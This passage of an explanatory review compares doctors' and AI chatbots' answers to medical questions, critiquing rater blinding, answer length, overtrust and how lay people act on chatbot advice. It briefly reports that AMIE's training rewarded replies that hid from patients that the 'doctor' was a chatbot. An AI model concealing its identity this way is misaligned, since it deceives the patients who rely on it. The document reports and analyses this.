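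Randomization makes this a better kind of test than a comparison of two panels that the researchers assembled differently. The experiment also measured whether physicians followed the advice, as well as how they rated it. As with the MIT study's blinded ratings, similar scores do not rule out a modest effect, and the smallest effect the experiment could have detected depends on how many physicians took part.

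The two studies could also both be right. In the MIT study, physicians graded answers and were told on the form that the purpose was to validate AI output, which gave them a reason to look for faults. A physician who asks for a consultation wants help with a case and may care less about where it comes from. The AI systems also differed, and by 2026 many physicians had more experience using them. The older findings on algorithm aversion may not describe these physicians well.

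### What this means for the accuracy grades

The possible bias matters for the rest of the study because four unblinded physicians also decided which AI answers went into the high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. Three of the four made up the unblinded panel, so the panel's ratings of the AI answers are largely the same ratings that determined the groups.

On average, the blinded panel's accuracy totals for the AI answers were 1.11 points higher, or 0.37 points per physician. For four physicians, the difference would be about 1.5 points. If the four had been as lenient as the blinded panel, an AI answer that scored 9, just below the cutoff for high accuracy, would have scored about 10.5 and moved into the high-accuracy group.

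Under the preprint's cutoff for three physicians, a total of 7 or more counts as high accuracy. The blinded panel's average was 8.11, with a standard deviation of 0.96, so at most about 17 percent of the AI answers can have fallen below 7. The original four physicians had put 44 percent in the low-accuracy group. Part of the difference is due to the cutoff, since a yes and two maybes are enough for a 7, while an answer graded by four physicians needed at least as many yeses as maybes. With a cutoff of 8, the blinded panel's low-accuracy share could have been as high as about 43 percent.

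The study's claim that lay people trust inaccurate AI answers too much is in tension with its claim that physicians who know the source are biased against AI. If the physicians who set the grades were biased, they probably marked some sound answers as low accuracy, and lay participants were right to trust those answers. If they were not biased, the grades are more reliable, but the blinded panel must have missed many of the faults, and the case for bias disappears.

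Shekar and colleagues write that even the experts who establish "the objective truth of our research" can be biased, but they do not apply this caution to their own accuracy groups, which they describe as the "ground truth".

Knowing the source may have had a limited effect on the results. If it lowered every AI answer's score by about the same amount, the high-accuracy answers would still be better than the low-accuracy ones, and only the label "low accuracy" would be too harsh. The order would change if the physicians were especially hard on certain kinds of answer, such as hedged ones.

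The blinded panel graded all 150 AI answers, including the 60 that lay participants read, so the researchers could re-sort those 60 by the blinded grades and check whether participants trusted the less accurate ones less. If trust still hardly varied, the evidence of overtrust would be stronger, because it would no longer depend on graders who knew they were judging AI.

### Comparing physicians with lay participants

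The physicians and the lay participants did different tasks, so it would be misleading to say simply that the public preferred AI and doctors did not.

| | Lay participants, Experiment 2 | Blinded physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 96 | 6 |
| Answers | 30 from doctors, 60 from AI | 150 from doctors, 150 from AI |
| Questions | Different for each type of answer | The same for doctors and AI |
| Closest item to accuracy | "Is this a valid response?" (yes or no) | Is all the information accurate? (yes, maybe or no) |
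| Result | AI ahead | Doctors slightly ahead, not significant |
| Completeness item | "Complete and satisfactory" (1 to 5) | Thorough, relevant and free of padding (yes, maybe or no) |
| Result | AI ahead | Doctors slightly ahead, not significant |

The lay participants saw equal numbers of high- and low-accuracy AI answers, but 56 percent of the answers the model originally produced were high-accuracy. When the participants' validity ratings are weighted to match that proportion, about 91 percent are "yes" for AI answers, compared with 81 percent for doctors' replies. The blinded physicians marked "yes" for accuracy for 70 to 85 percent of AI answers and 75 to 87 percent of doctors' replies.

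The lay participants rated AI about ten points higher, while the physicians rated the doctors the same or slightly higher. The absolute percentages are not comparable because the lay question was looser, but a looser question should raise the figures for both sources, so the direction of the gap is more informative. It suggests that the AI answers had something that appealed to lay readers but did not affect a physician's judgment of accuracy.

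Clarity is the most likely explanation for the difference between lay and physician ratings. Lay participants found the AI answers much easier to understand, while physicians know abbreviations like "PCP" and "Subcut." and can look past a misspelling to the advice. The study can't confirm this because the physicians' form had no items on clarity, trust or satisfaction. The physicians might well have agreed that the AI answers were better written.

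Health professionals in another study did prefer AI text when they were asked to rate more than its accuracy. The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity* includes a British experiment by Haag and colleagues (2025) in which 58 experts and lay people rated messages encouraging exercise. Both groups rated the messages written by a GPT model as more appropriate, engaging, effective and professional than those written by health professionals or lay people. Encouraging someone to exercise requires less medical judgment than answering a question about surgery, and no patients took part. But the two groups' agreement suggests that physicians and the public differed in the MIT study partly because they were asked to rate different things.

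## Other studies in which raters did not know who wrote the answer

The best-known blinded comparison of doctors and a chatbot is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, April 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators verify the credentials of the health professionals who reply. Each question had a verified physician's reply from October 2022. That December, the researchers entered each question into a fresh ChatGPT session running GPT-3.5.

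Five licensed health professionals rated the answers, with three of them assigned to each question. They read the question and both answers, which were in random order and labeled "response 1" and "response 2". The researchers had removed giveaways such as a statement that the writer was an AI. Raters first chose the better response, then scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

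They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 52 | 211 |
| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The raters were also co-authors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. They were supposed to consider accuracy as part of quality rather than score it separately, and one published example suggests how easily they could miss an error. A person had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that after two to six hours it had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve, and that a stomachache would be a reason to go to an emergency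 room. ChatGPT also recommended contacting a health care provider about any pain, but told a person without symptoms that it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had already passed through the digestive system. If only a few hours had gone by, the two answers contradict each other. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer and gave it 4.67 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's.

The raters' preferences also depended on more than information. When a runner asked about a head injury, the physician's list of warning signs scored higher for quality than ChatGPT's answer (4.67 against 4.33), but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy.

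### Do longer answers win?

ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long as the physicians'. Raters may take a long answer as a sign of effort or thoroughness, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could have mistaken length for empathy. Length can also undermine the blinding, because a rater who sees a 50-word answer next to a 200-word one can probably guess which came from the chatbot.

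The researchers checked for this by looking only at the longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4 percent of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0 percent when it was in the longest quarter. We can use these percentages and the overall figure to roughly estimate how often raters preferred ChatGPT over the other replies.

| Physician replies, by length | Evaluations preferring ChatGPT |
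|---|---|
| Shorter half | about 86% |
| Between the median and the longest quarter | about 81% |
| Longest quarter | 62% |

ChatGPT's lead therefore shrinks considerably as the physicians write more. Ayers and colleagues stress that it never disappears, but they did not compare answers of equal length. The longest quarter of physician replies starts at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. We also can't simply extend the trend to equal lengths, because physicians who write more may also be more careful, and their replies might have been rated better for that reason.

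The MIT study comes closer to a fair test because all three types of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Its six blinded physicians did not rate the AI answers higher. Its lay participants preferred the high-accuracy AI answers, but by less than half a point for trust and completeness. The gaps in the Reddit study were larger, at 0.87 points for quality and 1.50 for empathy.

This fits the idea that length produced much of ChatGPT's lead among clinicians, though the two studies differ in other ways. The MIT researchers used an older model. Their physicians saw one answer at a time and rated completeness on a scale that penalized padding. They did not rate empathy, where ChatGPT's lead was largest in the other study. Length is not the whole explanation among lay people, who preferred AI text at similar lengths in the study by Sun and colleagues.

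### Specialist questions about medicines

Longer answers can also get lower ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of advice about medicines, ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the physicians, but evaluators rated the quality of its information markedly lower. They found factually wrong information in its answers three to eight times as often as in the physicians'.

The questions were much harder than those on Reddit. They came from health professionals, mostly physicians, and concerned complex problems of drug treatment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may cope with lay people's questions but still not meet a professional's needs. This matters for Ayers and colleagues' idea of having a chatbot draft replies for physicians to edit. If the drafts contain errors, the physician has to search for them, which could take longer than writing the reply when the question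 is difficult.

The evaluators in this study recognized nearly all the chatbot answers, so the blinding failed almost completely. Some of the low ratings could reflect the same suspicion of AI that may have affected the MIT study's unblinded panel. Suspicion is a less convincing explanation for the factual errors they reported, because they had to find something wrong in the text, though evaluators who expect errors will look harder for them.

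### Consultations by text chat

Forum replies and written queries leave out most of what a doctor does in a consultation, including asking questions. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google compared 20 primary care physicians with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model they had trained for diagnostic conversations. The format resembled a common type of medical exam in which candidates interview actors who play patients.

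The study used 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each one, an actor had two consultations by text chat, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. AMIE and the physician then each filled in a questionnaire with a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan for the patient. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialists per scenario rated both the conversations and the questionnaires. Neither group knew which consultations were AMIE's.

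AMIE's training helped hide its identity. The model practiced on simulated conversations while a second copy of it acted as a critic, and one of the critic's criteria was that the replies should not reveal that the "doctor" was a chatbot (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, the preprint of the study).

The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of 26 scales. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 of the cases. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales. Their ratings showed no significant difference on the other two, which covered whether the advice to escalate a case was appropriate and whether the answers were free of invented information. The scales are not independent evidence, but every significant difference favored AMIE.

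Length could again explain part of the result. AMIE wrote significantly more than the physicians and structured its messages more, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made it seem to spend more time on the patient. Specialists reading the transcripts might also have guessed from the length and structure which messages came from an AI.

The results for diagnosis are harder to attribute to length. AMIE named the correct condition more often than the physicians did, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on each list or the first ten. Counting more diagnoses favors AMIE because the physicians listed only about five on average, but list length doesn't affect the comparison of first diagnoses. When an automated grader repeated the comparison, AMIE's lead was statistically significant only when the grader counted four or more diagnoses, so its advantage on the first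 diagnosis is less certain. AMIE also diagnosed about as well from transcripts of the physicians' consultations as from its own, which suggests that it was better than the physicians at interpreting patients' answers but no better at asking questions.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by live text chat and had only two practice sessions. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new condition of concern, although ruling out disease makes up most of primary care. Tu and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of normal practice.

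A pilot for a later version of AMIE gives some idea of how much the text format limited the physicians' performance. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports scores for AMIE and physicians in consultations by text, audio, and video with sound.

| | Text | Audio | Video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking, AMIE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| History taking, physicians | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
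| Communication and education, AMIE | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Communication and education, physicians | 72.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Physicians took a patient's history much better when they could talk, and almost matched AMIE in the audio consultations. Their scores for communication and education barely changed. Both results are tentative, because the pilot was small and used an automated system instead of blinded human raters to score the consultations. If they are confirmed, the text format explains only part of the physicians' poor performance in the earlier study.

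### How the designs differ

The table compares the studies in which raters scored both doctors' and AI answers without knowing who wrote them. The MIT study has two rows because its lay participants and physicians did different tasks.

| Study | Doctors' answers | Model | Raters | What they scored | Errors included on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Reddit replies | GPT-3.5 | Five health professionals, three per question | Better answer, quality, empathy | No |
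| Shekar and colleagues, Experiment 2 | HealthTap replies | text-davinci-002 | 96 lay people | Validity, trust, completeness and other items | Yes: half the AI answers were low-accuracy |
| Shekar and colleagues, blinded physicians | HealthTap replies | text-davinci-002 | Six physicians | Accuracy, strength, completeness | No |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Replies to health professionals' questions | ChatGPT | Three evaluators, who recognized nearly all the AI answers | Quality of information, factual errors | No |
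| Tu and colleagues | Live text chats | AMIE | Patient actors and specialists | Conversation, diagnosis, management plan | No |

Only the MIT researchers deliberately gave raters a large share of weak AI answers. The other studies used the AI's answers without selecting for quality, so they can show which source did better overall but provide little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

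None of the studies in the table looks at messages from patients to their own clinics. The best comparison for those messages is the Duke University survey by Cavalier and colleagues, in which the AI replies scored higher but also tended to be longer.

### Where lay people and clinicians agree

Clinicians and lay people mostly agree about how well an answer reads. When Ruben and colleagues showed online participants answers to some of the same Reddit questions, the participants, like the clinicians, rated the chatbot's answers higher on quality and empathy. They also liked the chatbot's answers more. The researchers found in the text that the chatbot more often praised patients for seeking help, encouraged them to follow up and acknowledged their feelings. In the AMIE study, both actors and specialists also preferred the AI's side of the conversation.

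Lay people and physicians differ more over whether an answer is right. In the MIT study, only the lay participants favored the AI answers, and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* found a similar split. The specialists who assessed AMIE found its diagnoses more accurate, but they were judging a much stronger system than text-davinci-002.

Clinicians sometimes give higher ratings than lay people. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes AMIE's conversations with real patients at a primary care clinic, 98 of which clinicians evaluated. Both groups gave mostly favorable ratings, but the clinicians were more positive than the patients on the questions that both answered. More than 20 percent of patients declined to rate some items, including whether they felt confident about the care provided. Real patients may be harder to please than actors or online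 volunteers because they want help with a problem.

### Does the MIT result apply to newer models?

Shekar and colleagues expect the problems they found to persist in newer language models, and perhaps to grow. Their argument combines two claims, one about how often AI answers are wrong and one about whether readers notice. Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers that are wrong and that a reader accepts:

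accepted errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that readers accept

In the MIT study, 44 percent of the model's answers were low-accuracy, and participants called such answers valid 87 percent of the time. If every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong, participants accepted wrong answers in about 38 percent of all cases (0.44 × 0.87). The true figure must be lower, because many of those answers were debatable rather than wrong.

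Suppose a better model is wrong 15 percent of the time and readers are as accepting as before. Accepted errors would fall to about 13 percent of all answers, and would rise only to 15 percent if readers accepted every wrong answer. Readers in the MIT study already accepted nearly everything, so the share of accepted errors depends mainly on how often the model is wrong.

#### How often answers are wrong

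The 15 percent is close to the share of GPT-4o's answers that fell short in a Penn State study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The study drew attention in 2026 for finding that chatbots answer everyday health questions with about 76 percent accuracy. In a week-long competition, 34 students and staff put real or imagined health questions to a chatbot of their choice. Nine physicians then divided up the 212 answers, so only one physician judged each.

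| Model | Answers | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-8b | 6 | 50.0% |
| All | 212 | 76.2% |

An answer counted as accurate if the physician gave it at least 3 for validity on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant "average". Only 56 percent of the answers scored 4 or 5. The share of high-accuracy answers in the MIT study was also 56 percent, but the scales are too different to compare the two figures. Two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lowers the average, and GPT-4o's figure is based on only 26 answers, about four of which did not count as accurate.

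The physicians also gave about a third of the answers a score of 3 or more for harm. The competition may have encouraged such answers by offering $1,000 for the most harmful submissions as well as $1,000 for the best one. In Penn State's own account, *Calling Doctor GPT*, the researchers describe the error rate as roughly double that of human physicians, but no physicians answered these questions, so that comparison does not come from the study itself.

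The competition took place in the fall of 2024, and the study's presentation at a conference in June 2026 made its figures seem more current than they are. Systems have improved considerably since. A Microsoft study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

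| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures are the shares of diagnoses that matched a known answer, so a pleasant or long reply could not raise the score. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests the gains are not confined to Microsoft's system.

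The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would usually handle such complex cases. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Still, other recent work has similar results. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes MIRA, a system that works with health records and correctly diagnosed nearly 88 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for a panel of physicians. It also describes a test in which AMIE did as well as 21 primary care physicians, and sometimes better, across 100 scenarios with several visits each.

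The MIT study's 44 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model is wrong. The amount of overtrust measured also depends on the model's accuracy. The lay participants would have called about 91 percent of text-davinci-002's answers valid, while physicians put 56 percent in the high-accuracy group, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the same people called 91 percent of answers valid from a model that was right 85 percent of the time, the gap would shrink to 6 points without any change in their behavior.

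#### Whether readers notice

The other part of the argument, that lay people are poor at spotting wrong answers, has held up better. Nothing in the later studies suggests that they have become good at it, and better models may make errors harder to spot. The remaining errors are likely to be in difficult cases, where lay readers are least able to judge, and may come with a clear and sympathetic explanation. People who have received many good answers also have less reason to check the next one. Patients' high average trust could therefore be about right for the answers overall, yet still lead them to trust one that is wrong.

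There is little direct evidence on this, and the ten lay raters in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* are too few to settle it. The AMIE researchers know how the actors rated each consultation and whether the diagnosis was right, so they could check whether the actors gave lower ratings when AMIE was wrong. However, an actor who has studied a case may know more about it than a patient would.

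## What people do with AI medical advice

People's ratings of an answer may not match whether they act on it. Participants in the MIT study only imagined what they would do as the patient. Other researchers have measured decisions by having people use a chatbot to work out what is wrong, or by giving them AI advice that is sometimes false. In surveys, people have reported what they did with such advice in their own lives.

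### An experiment with three chatbots and a control group

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The 1,298 participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, as in the MIT study, but in proportions that matched the national population.

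Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

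Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, respectively. Command R+ searches the internet before answering. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then picked one of five levels of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each person completed up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

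The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, with no human user involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant condition named by participants | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | at most about 48% |
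| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Right level of care, participants | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group's rate of naming a relevant condition is estimated from the reported odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Chatbot users succeeded 34.5 percent of the time, which gives odds of 0.53. The control group's odds were 1.76 times that, or 0.93, which gives a success rate of about 48 percent.

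People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. With 600 responses in each group, a difference of up to about seven percentage points is still possible. Bean and colleagues write on their project page that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The experiment showed this for identifying the condition, but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

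### Where the conversations failed

Accuracy first fell when participants described the problem to the chatbot. The models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69 percent of the time in conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to consider.

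The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Small differences in wording could change the chatbot's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told NPR that the first had written of "the worst headache I've ever had" and the second had not (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). A doctor would have asked how bad the headache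 was and how quickly it came on.

The second loss, between the conversation and the participant's answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their answers. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

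This supports one part of the MIT study's argument, that lay people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. But simple overtrust does not explain it. Participants who trusted the chatbot completely would have copied all its suggestions and scored much higher, because one correct condition was enough. Many left out a correct suggestion. When asked to justify their choices, two participants appeared to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

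People also had different tasks in the two studies. Participants in the MIT study read one short, finished answer to a question somebody else had written, so they could not leave out a symptom and did not have to choose between several diagnoses in a long conversation. A rating study can therefore miss the first problem Bean and colleagues found, that people may not give the chatbot the information it needs.

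The experiment is also relevant to the MIT abstract's claim that AI answers lead people to seek unnecessary care. Bean and colleagues had doctors establish how urgent each case was, which Shekar and colleagues did not. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency, so in these scenarios they chose too little care more often than too much. Those using GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant.

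### Do exams and simulated patients predict this?

Developers often test medical models with exam questions or simulated patients. Bean and colleagues tried both, to see whether either would have revealed the problem.

The researchers selected 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, on the same conditions as the users' scenarios. The models mostly reached the usual passing score of 60 percent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

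For the simulation, a second language model played the patient and talked to the chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent, well above the human participants' rates. They were also far too consistent, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients were not reliably hard for people.

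This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated patients, including MAI-DxO's. The human actors in the AMIE study were more like real patients, but they talked to a specialized system. Participants in the Oxford experiment used general-purpose chatbots and had to decide what to mention.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since corrected some of the problems. That version, GPT-4o, is several generations old. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, about 16 months before publication, so its figures don't measure the performance of current chatbots.

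Newer models could improve results by giving better advice on where to seek care, where even GPT-4o alone was right only 64.7 percent of the time, and by asking users for missing symptoms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reports that OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians on its latest model's health answers, partly to make it more likely to ask follow-up questions.

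The second loss is less certain to shrink because it depends on what people do with several plausible suggestions. The tested models could already name a relevant condition almost every time, yet their users still did worse than people with a search engine. Bean and colleagues say that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Repeating the experiment with a current chatbot would answer this question much better than another exam score.

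Riddle also describes a study in which Mount Sinai researchers entered medical scenarios into a chatbot themselves. It treated 52 percent of the emergencies as less serious than they were, although it recognized textbook ones. OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT this way. The objection is fair, but real users would not necessarily get better results, since models in the Oxford experiment did worse with real users than when researchers supplied the full scenario.

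### Wrong AI advice about skin photographs

In a conversation, it is hard to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a badly described problem. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by giving everyone the same kind of photographs and controlling when the AI was wrong. The team included researchers from MIT and Columbia University. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint.

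In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a mole). They judged each photograph once with an AI prediction and once without. The AI's predictions were correct for ten of the 12.

The AI raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. Most of the gain came from participants mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanomas, which raised their accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 percentage points. Half the photographs showed harmless moles, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

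The researchers showed some participants only the AI's prediction and its confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
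| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced the biggest gains and the biggest losses. They still helped overall because the AI was usually right:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7

If the gains and losses per photograph stayed the same, the explanations would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61 percent.

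Participants scored 75.8 percent, but would have scored 83.3 percent if they had always copied the AI. They relied on it too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. People in the MIT study also had trouble telling good advice from bad, but this study had a known correct answer for every photograph and measured the effect on people's decisions.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how an explanation can mislead. The AI had mistaken an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a lay reader has little basis for judging how much of it is worrying. Participants also benefited from written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, which suggests that they responded more to the fluency of the text than to its quality.

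There is strong evidence that people deferred to wrong predictions, but weaker evidence that written explanations made this worse. Comparing the explanations with the prediction alone gave a p-value of 0.035, and the study ran many tests. The researchers also note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Were the doctors more resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of a wider range of skin diseases and entered up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 percent of cases. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Zewe (2026) says in the MIT news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

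That conclusion is less certain because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with. They were right 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could drop by at most 11.5 points. Lay participants, who chose between two options and started near 70 percent, could drop much more. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway could adopt the AI's wrong answer without any change in accuracy.

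Because the two tasks are not directly comparable, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. The deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 13 points). This modestly supports the idea that expertise protects people. However, the measure also counts people who ignored the AI and got the same photographs wrong.

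Physicians may also resist the AI less if they see its answer before forming an opinion. When they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they made their own diagnosis first. The 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so each side of this comparison has roughly 20 people, and the difference is about four people. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

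### Physicians with no knowledge to fall back on

Physicians were much easier to mislead in two experiments where their medical knowledge could not help them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 105 physicians through Prolific for the first experiment and 118 for the second. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well or badly for both groups.

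For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
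| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

By acting on a wrong AI label, physicians could produce results that seemed to confirm it. In Experiment 1, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "high sensitivity" and 17 of the 30 labeled "low sensitivity". At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, when the difference came from the physician's own treatment decisions. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, but on average only about three "high sensitivity" patients went untreated.

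The AI labels only partly explain why physicians overrated the useless drug in Experiment 2. Physicians gave it a rating of 47 even for patients labeled as poor responders. Most patients recovered whatever the physician did, and people readily credit a treatment when recovery follows it. The labels account for the 20 points by which physicians rated the drug higher for the other group.

It is also unclear how much presenting the labels as AI-generated affected the results, because neither experiment had a comparison group whose labels came from a human expert. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that the researchers had not presented as AI-generated. Vinas and colleagues add that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that somebody had tested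 the system.

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. Physicians can resist wrong advice about a rash they recognize, but their medical training helps little when they know nothing about the disease, as is usually the case for lay people reading a medical answer.

### How many people use AI for health advice

None of these experiments involved people making decisions about their own health, so the main evidence on that comes from surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51 percent of US adults use AI chatbots for any purpose. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,343 adults, found that 32 percent turn to AI for health information. In a YouGov survey, only 8 percent of Americans named AI as the first place they go for it.

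The most detailed survey is by Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with health care costs. They surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025 and found that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

Most people who had used AI this way in the past 30 days described it as an addition to seeing a doctor. Fifty-nine percent used it for research before a visit and 56 percent after one. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), 84 percent still saw a health care provider. But 14 percent said they had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them.

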